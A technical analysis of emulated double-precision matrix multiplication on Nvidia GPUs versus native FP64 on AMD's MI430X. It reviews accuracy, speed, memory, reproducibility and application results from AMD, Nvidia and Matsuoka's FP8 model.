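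### Emulation and native FP64 in the same program

Emulation and extra native FP64 speed up different parts of a program, and the overall gain depends on both. By Amdahl's law, if GEMM takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. Nvidia's 200 TFLOPS of emulated DGEMM would make s about 6 on Rubin.

| Share of time in GEMM | Whole-program speed with emulation |
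|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.03 times |
| 10% | 1.09 times |
| 35% | 1.4 times |
| 65% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 4.0 times |

If a program running on Rubin's native circuits spends 35% of its time in large matrix products, emulation makes it 1.4 times as fast. An MI430X would do the matrix products 8.7 times as fast as those circuits if its matrix rate equals its projected vector rate. If the rest of the program performs 3.2 operations per byte, the median on Perlmutter, the MI430X would run the whole program 3.1 times as fast as Rubin without emulation and more than twice as fast as Rubin with it. At 0.5 operations per byte, its lead over Rubin with emulation would shrink to about 8%.

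## Tests of emulated matrix multiplication: accuracy, speed and memory

Emulation can replace only the large matrix products in a program, and AMD disputes how well it does even that. In January 2026, Nicholas Malaya, an AMD fellow who later co-wrote the company's November study, raised objections about its accuracy on difficult problems, its compliance with the FP64 standard, and its memory use. Dan Ernst, Nvidia's senior director of supercomputing products, answered all three. The Register published the exchange, according to Dataconomy, and TechBriefly reproduced the main quotations.

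Malaya accepted that emulation does well on benchmarks such as HPL, but he was concerned about ill-conditioned problems, which magnify small errors. He said "suddenly it starts to break down" in materials science, combustion codes and banded linear systems (whose matrices have non-zero entries only near the diagonal). He added that Nvidia's algorithms do not follow every rule of IEEE 754, the standard that defines FP64, and that emulation used about twice as much memory in AMD's data.

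Ernst replied that Nvidia's studies had found emulation at least as accurate as native matrix circuits. He said that the difference between positive and negative zero matters little to most HPC users, and that Nvidia had added routines to handle NaN and infinity. He conceded that emulation uses more memory but said that the increase affects only one operation in an application, typically on matrices of a few gigabytes.

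AMD became more critical of emulation during the year. In January, Malaya estimated that emulation offers minimal benefit for 60 to 70% of HPC workloads, which leaves 30 to 40% that might gain. By November, AMD said emulation suits less than 10%, and Kampman reported a claim that it triples memory use. The measurements in AMD's own study support the objection about memory but weaken the one about ill-conditioned problems.

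### The set-up of AMD's tests

Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied random square matrices on three chips: AMD's MI355X, Nvidia's B200 and Nvidia's GB300, which pairs a B300 GPU with an Arm processor. They tested scheme II with GEMMul8, an open-source library from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and measured the accuracy of scheme I with a second library, ozablas. Each speed is the average of 50 timed runs, and the code is public.

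The tests cover single multiplications, not complete applications, so they cannot show how errors develop over a long simulation. They also leave out Nvidia's cuBLAS, which sets its precision automatically, whereas GEMMul8 users choose the number of moduli in advance. None of the tests ran on the MI430X, Rubin or Rubin HPC. Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a simulation chip planned for 2028, on 16 November without disclosing its FP64 rate, according to Peddie (2026) in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*.

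### Condition number

A matrix stretches some vectors more than others. Its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest:

κ(A) = σ_max / σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the matrix's largest and smallest singular values. The number matters most when a program solves equations. Take x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, whose solution is x = 1, y = 1. If the last number changes to 2.0002, the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. The condition number here is about 40,000, so a tiny error in the data can change the answer completely. At 10¹⁷, a solver that works with 16 digits may return none of them correctly.

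Świrydowicz and colleagues generated pairs of 4,096-row matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10¹⁷ and multiplied them with native FP64 and with scheme II. They measured the relative difference

‖C_emulated − C_native‖ / ‖C_native‖

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The difference did not depend on the condition number. It depended only on the number of moduli, and once there were enough, adding more brought no improvement. Scheme I behaved the same way with respect to its slices, although the ozablas results with six and eight slices still fell well short of FP64's own precision.

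So Malaya's January objection does not hold for a single multiplication. Multiplying by an ill-conditioned matrix does not magnify rounding errors the way solving equations with it does. A solver would magnify any error in the product, but it would do the same to errors from native FP64, so emulation has no special weakness if its errors are equally small to begin with.

The test uses the native result as its reference instead of the exact one, so it shows that the methods agree, not that they are correct, as Świrydowicz and colleagues acknowledge. The matrices were also easy for emulation. Their singular values are evenly spaced, so in a matrix with condition number 10¹⁷ all but the smallest lie within a factor of about 4,100 of each other. Random rotations then mix them, leaving entries of broadly similar size. Emulation has trouble with entries of very different sizes, which a high condition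 number does not by itself produce.

### Rescaled matrices

In a second experiment, Świrydowicz and colleagues deliberately produced such entries. They took random matrices A and B with 1,024 rows and a diagonal matrix D whose entries are powers of two with random exponents between −m and m, and multiplied AD by D⁻¹B. In exact arithmetic D cancels, so the product is AB.

Native FP64 gave the same result for every m, since scaling by powers of two is exact. Emulation lost accuracy even at modest values of m. From about m = 34, the size of the whole result was visibly wrong with both 16 INT8 moduli and 12 FP8 moduli. The INT8 version deviated more. At m = 34, the scale factors range from 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴, a ratio of about 3 × 10²⁰. With one shared scale per row and column, the smallest entries become zero, although their products are as big as any other term in the sum.

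This is a fault in emulation with a fixed number of moduli, and it may explain some of the failures Malaya described. It could plausibly affect combustion codes, which track trace chemicals alongside abundant ones, at concentrations that can differ by many orders of magnitude. But AMD's experiment does not show how often real matrices have such a wide range of magnitudes. Rescaling would also fix the fault in this case, because the same D applies to every row of A.

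### Automatic precision and fallback

Nvidia's answer is to inspect the matrices first. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, describe the system in cuBLAS, which they call Automatic Dynamic Precision. For each dot product it estimates

extra bits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among the products

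and adds one bit for safety. The highest requirement in the matrix decides the number of slices, and the software falls back on the native circuits if that many would be slower.

For AMD's rescaled matrices at m = 34, the rule gives about 34 + 34 − 0 = 68 extra bits. Adding the usual 53 bits and the safety bit brings the total to 122 bits, or 16 slices. Scheme I would then need 136 INT8 products, compared with 28 for seven slices. Nvidia's software would almost certainly switch to native FP64 and return an accurate result at native speed.

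Schwarz and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the same problem, which the numerical analyst James Demmel and co-workers designed to expose fixed-point arithmetic. It shifts the pattern of large and small entries from one row to the next, so no single rescaling can remove it. Without fallback, the error became large once the range exceeded the available bits, but with fallback it stayed close to that of ordinary FP64 multiplication. On random matrices with entries between 0 and 1, emulation met the strictest of Demmel's accuracy grades without falling back. That grade is based on the error in each entry of the result separately, whereas AMD's measure can hide a large relative error in a small entry.

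The inspection added less than 10% to the running time, even in what Schwarz and colleagues describe as the worst case. With the inspection included, scheme I ran up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on a GB200 and 13.2 times as fast on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation-class chip with very little native FP64.

They also used it in a QR factorisation, in which each step works on the results of earlier ones. On the RTX PRO 6000, the whole factorisation ran up to 3.7 times as fast as with native FP64 and was just as accurate. Most of its matrix products needed eight or nine slices. A fixed setting of seven was slightly faster, but its error grew gradually with the size of the matrix. The results give both companies some evidence, because automatic selection worked but the fixed setting was not quite accurate enough even for random matrices.

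How often real programs trigger the fallback is still unknown. Matsuoka's *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) treats this as an empirical question, and argues that an occasional fallback on the B300 would slow a program down, but not severely. The penalty depends heavily on the chip. In AMD's tests, a GB300 with 12 FP8 moduli multiplied large matrices about 67 times as fast as its native circuits did. If 1% of that arithmetic fell back to the native circuits, the total time would rise by about 66%. On Rubin, where Nvidia reports a ratio of 5.5, the increase would be less than 5%.

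Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* may provide an independent answer. The project aims to measure how the range and distribution of input values affect the speed of cuBLAS emulation, and to establish when emulation is safe and efficient and when the overhead is prohibitive.

### Speed and matrix size

Emulation was slower than native FP64 on small matrices and faster on large ones. The table shows the GEMMul8 speeds that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured, as multiples of native FP64 speed on the same chip.

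| Rows | MI355X, INT8, 12 moduli | MI355X, INT8, 16 moduli | B200, INT8, 12 moduli | B200, INT8, 16 moduli | B200, FP8, 12 moduli | GB300, FP8, 12 moduli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 13.4 |
| 4,096 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 2.74 | 2.10 | 1.25 | 28.0 |
| 16,384 | 2.34 | 1.79 | 4.86 | 3.65 | 1.77 | 57.8 |
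| 32,768 | 2.66 | 2.03 | 4.47 | 3.51 | 1.85 | 67.3 |
| 40,960 | 2.85 | 2.12 | – | – | – | – |

The INT8 columns with 12 moduli overstate the speedup from emulation, because 12 moduli give less than FP64 accuracy. Their product has about 95 bits, which by the strict rule leaves 41 bits, or about 12 decimal digits, per number in a matrix of 4,096 rows. FP64 accuracy takes 15 or 16 moduli, which lowers the maximum speed from 2.85 to 2.12 times native on the MI355X and from 4.86 to 3.65 times on the B200. The GB300 result of almost 80 times native speed also falls short of FP64 accuracy, because it used 10 FP8 moduli, which give about as many bits as 12 INT8 moduli.

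The GB300's speedups are so large because its native FP64 is slow, at only 1.1 TFLOPS. With 12 FP8 moduli at 32,768 rows, emulation raised that 67-fold to 74 TFLOPS, only 12% more than the 66 TFLOPS the MI355X reached in native FP64 at the same size. The MI355X was also fast at emulation, reaching 134 TFLOPS with 16 INT8 moduli, compared with 127 on the B200. Malaya said in January that AMD was exploring emulation on the MI355X to find suitable applications.

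Peak rates explain part of these results. The B200's INT8 rate is 112.5 times its native FP64 rate, so emulation that needs 16 INT8 products per multiplication can be at most 7.0 times faster than native FP64. GEMMul8 achieved about half that speedup. For FP8 with 12 moduli, Świrydowicz and colleagues give a ceiling of 9.4. That figure appears to be a mistake, because it counts one product per modulus, while the FP8 method in accurate mode needs 37 in all. With 37 products, the ceiling is about 3.0. The larger number of products also explains why FP8 was much slower than INT8 on the B200, although the chip runs both formats at the same peak rate.

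Matrix sizes that don't fit the hardware's blocks slow emulation more than native FP64. The MI355X's matrix circuits multiply INT8 blocks of 32 × 32, so a matrix of 4,097 rows needs an extra set of blocks for its last row. At such sizes native FP64 lost less than 5% of its speed, but emulation could lose more than 25%, because the penalty recurs in each of its 12 or 16 products. A library could reduce the loss by padding the matrix with zeros to 4,128 rows, which adds only 2.3% to the arithmetic.

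### Faster implementations

Emulation can run faster than it does in GEMMul8. In *EmuGEMM*, Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026) found that the main bottleneck in existing software was moving intermediate results to and from memory. For each modulus and each entry of the result, a simple program writes a 4-byte sum to memory, reads it back, takes the remainder and writes that as one byte, moving nine bytes in total. Lu and colleagues combined these steps into one routine that keeps the sum on the chip and writes only the one-byte remainder.

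With 15 moduli and matrices of 16,384 rows, their routine reached 165 TFLOPS on the B200, 4.6 times native FP64 speed. GEMMul8 reached 131 TFLOPS in AMD's test with 16 moduli, and the extra modulus explains only a small part of the difference. On the older GH200, which has much faster native FP64, their routine ran at 1.6 times native speed. For complex numbers, which quantum simulations use heavily, it ran at 5.5 times native speed on the B200 and 2.3 times on the GH200.

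In tests on small matrices, with 512 to 1,024 rows, Lu and colleagues' software outperformed other emulation libraries but not the native circuits. They still recommend native circuits for small matrices on chips that have them. Nvidia's library chooses between emulation and native circuits automatically, so a program with small matrices gains nothing from emulation but need not lose much.

Nvidia's November release of cuBLAS added scheme II, and the company published results for Rubin. Emulated DGEMM reached up to 175 TFLOPS on Rubin, 147 on the GB200 and 37 on the RTX PRO 6000. The Rubin result is 88% of Nvidia's preliminary specification of 200 TFLOPS. The MI430X's projected peak of 288 TFLOPS, if it covers matrix work, is 1.6 times Rubin's measured result.

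ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin chip has a new integer format, TI16, with values from −2,047 to 2,047, and that cuBLAS uses it for both schemes instead of FP8, which Matsuoka had considered the natural candidate. Remainders in that range allow moduli up to 4,095, each contributing almost 12 bits. By the strict rule, ten of them would be enough for a matrix of 4,096 rows, compared with 16 in INT8. AMD's measurements of INT8 and FP8 emulation are therefore a poor guide to Rubin's performance.

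Emulation's advantage on small matrices also depends on the speed of the GPU's native double precision. ServerNews reports speedups on the RTX PRO 6000 ranging from 10 times for the smallest matrices Nvidia tested to 23 times for the largest.

### Memory

With 40,960 rows each, the matrices A, B and C take 37.5 GB in FP64. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that GEMMul8 needs another 64 GB of workspace with 12 INT8 moduli and 83 GB with 16, for a total of about 100 to 120 GB.

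With r INT8 moduli, the workspace for large matrices is 3r + 4 bytes per entry of one matrix. This is consistent with storing one byte per modulus for each of A, B and the result, plus one 4-byte sum.

| Method | Workspace per entry | Total memory relative to native |
|---|---|---|
| Native FP64 | none | 1 |
| INT8, 12 moduli | 40 bytes | 2.7 |
| INT8, 16 moduli | 52 bytes | 3.2 |
| FP8, 12 moduli | 96 bytes | 5.0 |

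The three FP64 matrices themselves take 24 bytes per entry. AMD's "triple" is therefore accurate for INT8 at full precision but too low for FP8. At 40,960 rows, FP8 with 12 moduli would need about 200 GB, roughly all of a B200's memory, and Świrydowicz and colleagues got an out-of-memory error on that chip at that size.

Malaya's January figure of "about twice" may differ because of the method. At that time, Nvidia's released library used scheme I, which needs fewer pieces and does not store a remainder of the result for every modulus. Lu and colleagues fuse the steps, which reduces memory traffic but hardly changes the workspace, because keeping the 4-byte sums on the chip would save at most 4 of the 52 bytes. They advise programs short of memory to use scheme I where it is precise enough.

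Ernst's reply still has merit, because a program can reuse the same workspace for successive multiplications. The workspace only has to be big enough for the largest one. At 16,384 rows, each matrix takes about 2 GB, the size he had in mind, and the workspace with 16 moduli takes 13.3 GB, or 7% of a B200's memory. At 4,096 rows, the workspace takes 0.85 GB.

A library could also save memory by computing a very large product in strips. If it converted A once and then processed B and C in ten strips of columns, the workspace at 40,960 rows would fall from 83 GB to about 31 GB. Each strip would be 4,096 columns wide, which is enough to keep the hardware reasonably busy.

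Emulation's extra memory use remains a problem for simulations that already fill the GPU's memory. The online note *ozaki scheme* points out that memory capacity limits many HPC applications, and that emulation makes this worse. Such a simulation might have to shrink its grid or run on more GPUs to make room for even a few gigabytes of workspace. It would benefit more from the MI430X's 432 GB of memory than from faster matrix multiplication.

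### Reproducibility and the IEEE standard

Native FP64 can give slightly different answers on different chips, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. In FP64, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ is 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) is 1. Emulation adds integers exactly, so the order does not matter until the final reconstruction.

To test this, Świrydowicz and colleagues saved a set of matrices and multiplied them on all three chips. Each of the four scheme II settings gave bit-identical results on every chip. The native results differed between chips, and the difference grew with the condition number. That growth may mean little, because the team did not divide the difference by the size of the result, and their method of building the matrices makes the entries grow with the condition number. But the native results do disagree, which gives emulation a clear advantage, because engineers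 who move a simulation to a new machine can check it far more easily if the matrix products match exactly.

It also complicates the standard Malaya set in January, when he said that emulation would be ready once AMD could give a partner two programs, one native and one emulated, that produce the same answer, with the emulated one faster. If "the same" means identical bits, native FP64 results from two different chips do not meet that standard.

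Native matrix circuits also do not fully follow IEEE 754. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Graziani (2026) built software models of the matrix circuits in three generations of AMD chips, up to the MI300A and MI300X, and checked them bit for bit against the hardware with 10 million sets of random inputs. Matrix circuits differ between vendors, and between generations from the same vendor, in how they round, how wide their internal sums are and how they treat special values. Software cannot correct for these differences. Requiring full compliance only from emulation is therefore too strict.

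Malaya was still right about the specific gaps. Schwarz and colleagues confirm that their version treats negative zero as ordinary zero. If an input contains NaN or infinity, the software detects it and runs the native routine. Values that first become infinite or undefined during the multiplication are harder to handle. If a sum exceeds the FP64 range during the calculation, the native routine returns infinity or NaN, while emulation can bring the sum back into range and return an ordinary number. That number may be the better answer, but a program that relies on NaN to detect errors would miss the problem.

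### Results from complete applications

In January, Malaya proposed that the community assemble "a basket of apps" for judging emulation. Most of the published results come from Nvidia.

| Program | Chip | Gain over native FP64 | What the gain covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Espresso | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.5 times; nearly 3 with 39 bits | whole run |
| Coupled-cluster chemistry | GB200 | 1.4 times | whole run |
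| Coupled-cluster chemistry | Rubin | 2 times | whole run |
| BerkeleyGW | GB200 | 3.9 times | against native complex matrix products |
| BerkeleyGW | Rubin | 6.6 times | against native complex matrix products |

The Quantum Espresso result comes from Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, which accompanied the first release in October 2025. It shows how much the automatic selection of precision can limit the speedup. The software selected more than 55 bits, and the calculation ran 1.5 times as fast. When Nvidia's engineers set 39 bits by hand, the gain almost doubled and the output still agreed to 12 digits. The matrix products needed less precision than the guarantee required, but a user can learn this only by comparing the final results, as Nvidia did.

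The coupled-cluster results are also consistent with emulation speeding up only the matrix products. If those products ran the full 3.9 times faster on the GB200 and 5.5 times faster on Rubin, they took about 38% and 61% of the running time with native FP64. The larger share on Rubin makes sense, because its much higher memory bandwidth speeds up the rest of the program, while its native FP64 is slightly slower than the GB200's.

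Some evidence comes from outside the two companies. Lu and colleagues cite a companion study that used their routines in a semiconductor device simulation. The simulation achieved up to 51% higher throughput than the FP64 version on 40% fewer computing resources, at the same accuracy. Kawai and colleagues also measured gains of 1.03 to 1.81 times with GEMMul8 in OpenMX, although they used a consumer GPU with hardly any native FP64.

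These results contradict Malaya's doubt that emulation is good "in real, physical scientific simulations", if he meant all such simulations. But all of these programs calculate the behaviour of electrons, which involves unusually many large matrix products, and none is a combustion code or a banded solver, two of the cases he named. The closest published test of how errors build up over many steps is in weather forecasting and concerns FP32. Nvidia took data from an actual simulation and used ecTrans, a library that converts weather fields between two representations, to convert it 1,000 times in each direction. With emulated FP32, the errors in wind speed and temperature were no larger than with native FP32, and the matrix products ran 2.4 times as fast.

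## The analytical case for replacing native double precision with FP8

All application results so far come from programs that already multiply large matrices. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, argues that emulation can work for many other kinds of programs. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, which he released in June 2026 and revised until September, he proposes rewriting stencils, sparse products and Fourier transforms as matrix products and running them on FP8 circuits. If this works, it hardly matters that today's codes contain little GEMM, and AMD's main argument for the MI430X is much weaker.

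The title is stronger than the paper's formal claim. Matsuoka calls FP8 multiplication a "candidate dominant multiplication substrate" for the matrix-based calculations he surveyed, under stated conditions. His design also uses integer arithmetic, FP32 sums and some native FP64. He supports the claim with a performance model but has not yet measured the new routines it requires.

### Bandwidth that the B300 cannot use

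A seven-point stencil updates each cell of a grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours, which takes 14 operations. Matsuoka counts about 28 bytes of memory traffic per cell, so the arithmetic intensity is 0.5 operations per byte. The B300's memory delivers 8 TB/s, enough for 4 TFLOPS at that intensity. Its native FP64 circuits peak at 1.3 TFLOPS, so two-thirds of the bandwidth goes unused while FP8 circuits with a peak of 5,000 TFLOPS are idle.

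Emulation could therefore make this stencil up to 3.1 times as fast on the B300. The estimate is fairly cautious, because a program that reads and writes each cell once would move only 16 bytes per cell, and memory bandwidth would limit it to 7 TFLOPS.

The same stencil gains nothing on Rubin because memory limits it to 11 TFLOPS, below the chip's 33 TFLOPS of native FP64. Matsuoka's case is therefore much stronger for the B300 than for Rubin, the chip AMD compares with the MI430X.

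### A model with four costs

Matsuoka extends the roofline model with four costs of emulation:

| Cost | Symbol | What it counts | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | α | FP8 passes for each FP64 multiplication | 37 with 12 moduli |
| Memory traffic | β | bytes moved, relative to native FP64 | 1 if the pieces stay on the chip |
| Rebuilding | γ | time to turn the remainders into one FP64 result | about 90 small operations |
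| Conversion | c_q | integer instructions per modulus for each input number | 16 in Nvidia's software |

The chip can multiply, move data and convert inputs at the same time, so only the slowest of these sets the pace. The simpler version of the model then adds the rebuilding at the end:

running time = the longest of (multiplication, memory traffic, conversion) + rebuilding

By this formula, an emulated program runs as fast as it would on a chip with the same bandwidth and unlimited native FP64 if emulation adds no memory traffic, multiplication and conversion both finish while the data is moving, and rebuilding takes negligible time. Matsuoka acknowledges that this follows immediately from the formula, which assumes perfect overlap. Meeting all these conditions at once on a real chip is difficult.

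Multiplication is the easiest condition to meet. At full bandwidth, the B300 reads a trillion FP64 numbers per second. In a sparse matrix-vector product, each matrix entry needs one multiplication and one addition, which become 74 FP8 operations. Keeping up with that read rate therefore takes 74 TFLOPS, or 1.5% of the chip's FP8 peak. The FP8 instruction works on at least eight columns and a single vector fills only one, which raises the requirement to about 12% of peak.

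### Turning simulation into matrix products

To recast a stencil as a matrix multiplication, the software writes the seven coefficients as a row and the seven values around each cell as a column. Multiplying the row by a matrix of these columns updates many cells at once. Most grid values appear in several columns, but the software makes those copies on the chip, so they add no memory traffic. It converts the coefficients only once for the whole run.

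This is less efficient than it sounds because each FP8 instruction multiplies a 16×32 block by a 32×8 block. In a simple layout, 16 cells fill seven of the first block's 32 columns and the coefficients fill one of the second block's eight, so less than 3% of the multiplications are useful. With 37 passes at peak speed, the multiplications take about 3.8 picoseconds per cell, slightly longer than the 3.5 picoseconds needed to move 28 bytes. Matsuoka estimates that multiplication is about 70 times faster than the memory transfer, but he counts only the useful entries. Programmers would need a denser layout, and he cites several that other researchers developed for stencils at lower precision.

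For a sparse matrix, the software packs the non-zero entries into blocks 16 or 32 columns wide, fills the gaps with zeros and collects the matching entries of the vector. Multiplying by the extra zeros takes little time, but they must also be read from memory. A typical sparse product performs 0.2 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it to 1.6 TFLOPS on the B300, only 23% above the native rate. A matrix whose padding increases memory traffic by more than 23% would run faster on the native circuits.

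Fourier transforms split a signal into waves of different frequencies, and many simulations use them to solve equations on regular grids. To transform 1,024 points, the software can arrange them in a 32×32 grid. It transforms the columns by multiplying the grid by a fixed 32×32 matrix, multiplies each entry by its own fixed factor, and then transforms the rows the same way.

The pieces must stay on the chip in all of these cases. With the usual 12 moduli, scheme II turns an 8-byte FP64 number into 30 bytes of FP8 pieces. If the software wrote them to memory and read them back, it would move 68 bytes instead of 8. That would cut the stencil's memory limit from 4 TFLOPS to about 0.5, less than half of the B300's native rate. Matsuoka therefore calls for "fused" routines that convert, multiply and rebuild before anything returns to memory. The open-source library in AMD's tests stores its pieces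 in memory, so it would not be suitable here.

Matsuoka extends the argument from single operations to whole programs using the Berkeley "dwarfs", a 2006 list of recurring patterns in scientific computing. He reasons that if every pattern has a matrix form, then so does a program built from them. He concedes that the list is a guide to coverage and doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

One gap is that a matrix product can only compute weighted sums. A fluid code also has to calculate pressure from density and energy, and a combustion code reaction rates that rise exponentially with temperature. These formulas involve divisions, powers and exponentials in every cell and have no direct matrix form. They can also have high arithmetic intensity, which is where native FP64 helps most.

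### The cost that Nvidia's engineers found

Until July, the model had only three terms. Harun Bayraktar, John Gunnels and Peter Caday of Nvidia then pointed out in a private technical note that it left out the conversion of the inputs. Their note is known only through Matsuoka's account, which he published with their permission.

Before the FP8 circuits can start, the chip's general integer units must scale every input number, find its remainders and split them into pieces. The engineers counted 16 instructions per modulus in Nvidia's existing software, including an allowance for the FP8 pieces, or 192 per number for 12 moduli. At the 75 trillion integer instructions per second they assumed for the B300, the chip can convert about 0.39 trillion numbers per second, while its memory delivers a trillion.

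In a large matrix product, this matters less because each converted number takes part in many multiplications. A sparse product uses each matrix entry once, so it pays the full cost of conversion for two operations. The correction changed Matsuoka's projected gains over native FP64 on the B300 considerably:

| Operation | Operations per byte | Gain without conversion cost | Gain with conversion cost |
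|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense matrix product | 50 or more | 104 times | 104 times |
| Matrix times 8 vectors | 2 | 12 times | 4.8 times |
| Seven-point stencil | 0.5 | 3.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Matrix times 2 vectors | 0.5 | 3.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Sparse matrix times 1 vector | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 0.48 times |

Emulation would make the sparse product take twice as long. Matsuoka now assigns sparse products and dense products with a single vector to the B300's native circuits until someone writes faster conversion software. This is a large concession, since many simulations spend most of their time solving sparse systems. He adds that emulation is better suited to solvers that handle several vectors at once.

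Nvidia's library engineers had already corrected the model once, after Matsuoka counted one FP8 multiplication per modulus instead of three. The error made the ceiling for dense products about three times too high. Both corrections are more credible because they weakened the case for emulation, which Nvidia promotes.

The integer speed is still uncertain. In Part 2, a companion paper on Fourier transforms, Matsuoka derives 41.7 trillion instructions per second for the same chip. At that speed, the stencil's gain would fall from 2.4 times to about 1.3 times.

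### The 473 TFLOPS ceiling on Rubin

Nvidia rates Rubin at 17,500 TFLOPS in FP8. With 37 passes per multiplication, the most that emulation could deliver is

17,500 / 37 = 473 TFLOPS

Nvidia's specification of 200 TFLOPS for emulated DGEMM is 42% of this ceiling. Earlier versions of the paper used an FP8 rate of about 4,000 TFLOPS from third-party lists, which gave a ceiling of 108 TFLOPS, below Nvidia's specification. Matsuoka corrected the FP8 rate after Nvidia published the official figure on 30 June.

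Conversion keeps large matrices from reaching the ceiling on current hardware. In the companion paper *Ozaki 2.5*, Matsuoka explains that a cluster of cooperating thread blocks can share converted numbers only while it computes a 256×256 part of the result. For a 4,096×4,096 result, the chip has to convert each input number 16 times. Storing the converted numbers would avoid this but add too much memory traffic.

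Matsuoka projects about 235 TFLOPS for large square matrices, half the ceiling. This figure depends on a new set of moduli and on conversion routines that nobody has yet timed. The projection falls to 182 TFLOPS with the published moduli, and to 148 TFLOPS with the new moduli but the lower integer speed from Part 2.

For HPL, Matsuoka projects about 1.9 exaflops on 10,000 Rubin GPUs, or 190 TFLOPS each. AMD also projects 190 TFLOPS per GPU for the MI430X. If both projections are right, neither chip has a clear advantage on this benchmark, although AMD's would reach the result with native arithmetic and without new conversion software.

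Matsuoka suggests that slow conversion may also explain Nvidia's 200 TFLOPS. In his model, matrices with 500 to 900 rows would run at about this speed, and larger ones would run faster up to a limit. A general inefficiency would instead slow all sizes by a similar proportion. Timing DGEMM at a range of sizes would show which explanation is right.

Nvidia's November software uses the TI16 format instead of FP8 on Rubin, so the 42% compares Nvidia's figure with a method that its library apparently does not use on this chip. Using fewer moduli should reduce the conversion work and help Matsuoka's broader case, but he would have to recalculate the model's constants.

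### Fourier transforms and other exceptions

The three-dimensional Fourier transform is Matsuoka's other major exception. A grid with 1,024 points on each side holds about 1.07 billion complex numbers, or 17.2 GB in FP64. The program reads and writes the whole grid once for each dimension, which moves 103 GB and takes 12.9 milliseconds at the B300's bandwidth. Matsuoka estimates that the emulated version would take 63 to 87 milliseconds, 4.9 to 6.7 times as long.

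The delay comes from rebuilding each result, which takes 203 to 281 integer instructions. The emulated transform would still be 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the B300's native FP64, which takes about 116 milliseconds. An earlier version of the paper gave about 18 milliseconds for the emulated transform, but Matsuoka withdrew that figure in August after correcting the integer speed and other errors.

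This transform is not a good argument for the MI430X either. It takes about 161 billion operations, or 1.56 per byte, which is close to Rubin's ridge point. By the roofline model, Rubin's native circuits would run it at 96% of the memory limit, and an MI430X would be only about 10% faster. Programs dominated by such transforms need some native FP64, but less than 288 TFLOPS.

Matsuoka also lists work for which he has no matrix form, such as Monte Carlo simulation, which follows random samples. XSBench, one of the programs AMD profiled, is a Monte Carlo program. In another group of codes, each step is so small that the delay in starting GPU routines takes up most of the run time, so more FP64 throughput would not help them.

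For sums over long lists, Matsuoka proposes FP32 with Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error and feeds it back into the total. This is less accurate than FP64. Iterative solvers use such sums to choose each step and decide when to stop, so errors could slow them down or limit their final accuracy. Matsuoka leaves this to be tested for each solver and offers as an alternative an exact method that would take longer to develop.

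### What the model implies for Rubin and the MI430X

The same formula can test AMD's central claim, because it gives an emulated speed for any program that can be recast. The table applies it to Rubin with 12 moduli, on the assumption that the software converts each number once, when it arrives from memory. The third column uses Nvidia's existing conversion method, which takes 16 instructions per modulus. The fourth uses 4.3 instructions, the lowest number that Matsuoka projects for the published moduli on existing hardware. The fifth sets the conversion time to zero.

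| Operations per byte | Rubin, native | Emulated, existing conversion | Emulated, projected software | Emulated, free conversion | MI430X, native (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 11 | 11.7 |
| 3.2 | 33 | 10 | 37 | 70 | 74.6 |
| 5 | 33 | 16 | 58 | 110 | 116.5 |
| 9.8 | 33 | 31 | 114 | 216 | 228.3 |
| 12.4 | 33 | 39 | 144 | 273 | 288 |

All speeds are in TFLOPS. If conversion added no overhead, Rubin would come within 6% of the MI430X over this whole range, and AMD's advertised lead of 8.7 times would disappear for any code with a matrix form. With the existing conversion overhead, emulation on Rubin is slower than its native circuits below about 10.6 operations per byte. At 3.2 operations per byte, the Perlmutter median, emulation would take more than three times as long.

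At that median, the projected software would roughly match Rubin's native speed. Even if Matsuoka's model is right and all the code can be recast, the MI430X would still be about twice as fast in the range where most of AMD's advantage lies.

Conversion becomes a bigger problem with each generation. Rubin has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of the B300, and Matsuoka assumes that Rubin's integer units are no faster. Better software alone could bring emulated streaming code up to the memory limit on the B300, but he projects that such code would reach little more than half of the limit on Rubin.

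He therefore proposes new hardware, preferably a copy engine that converts numbers as they move from memory to the chip's local storage. The engine would have to perform 166 to 325 trillion small multiplications per second, or 1.3 to 2.6 times the capacity of Rubin's remaining INT8 matrix circuits. A special conversion instruction would be simpler. He estimates that its circuits would take up about as much area as native FP64 units capable of 1 to 2 TFLOPS.

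Neither option exists in a shipping chip. Matsuoka now describes the thesis as FP8 plus "a narrow deconstruction path", his term for the conversion hardware.

### AMD's response and other views

AMD responded within weeks. Joseph George, head of its AI and supercomputing business, said the company would not give up FP64 in the short term because scientific computing and simulation cannot compromise on precision, according to TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026). The headline describes mixed precision as the core of AMD's future HPC strategy.

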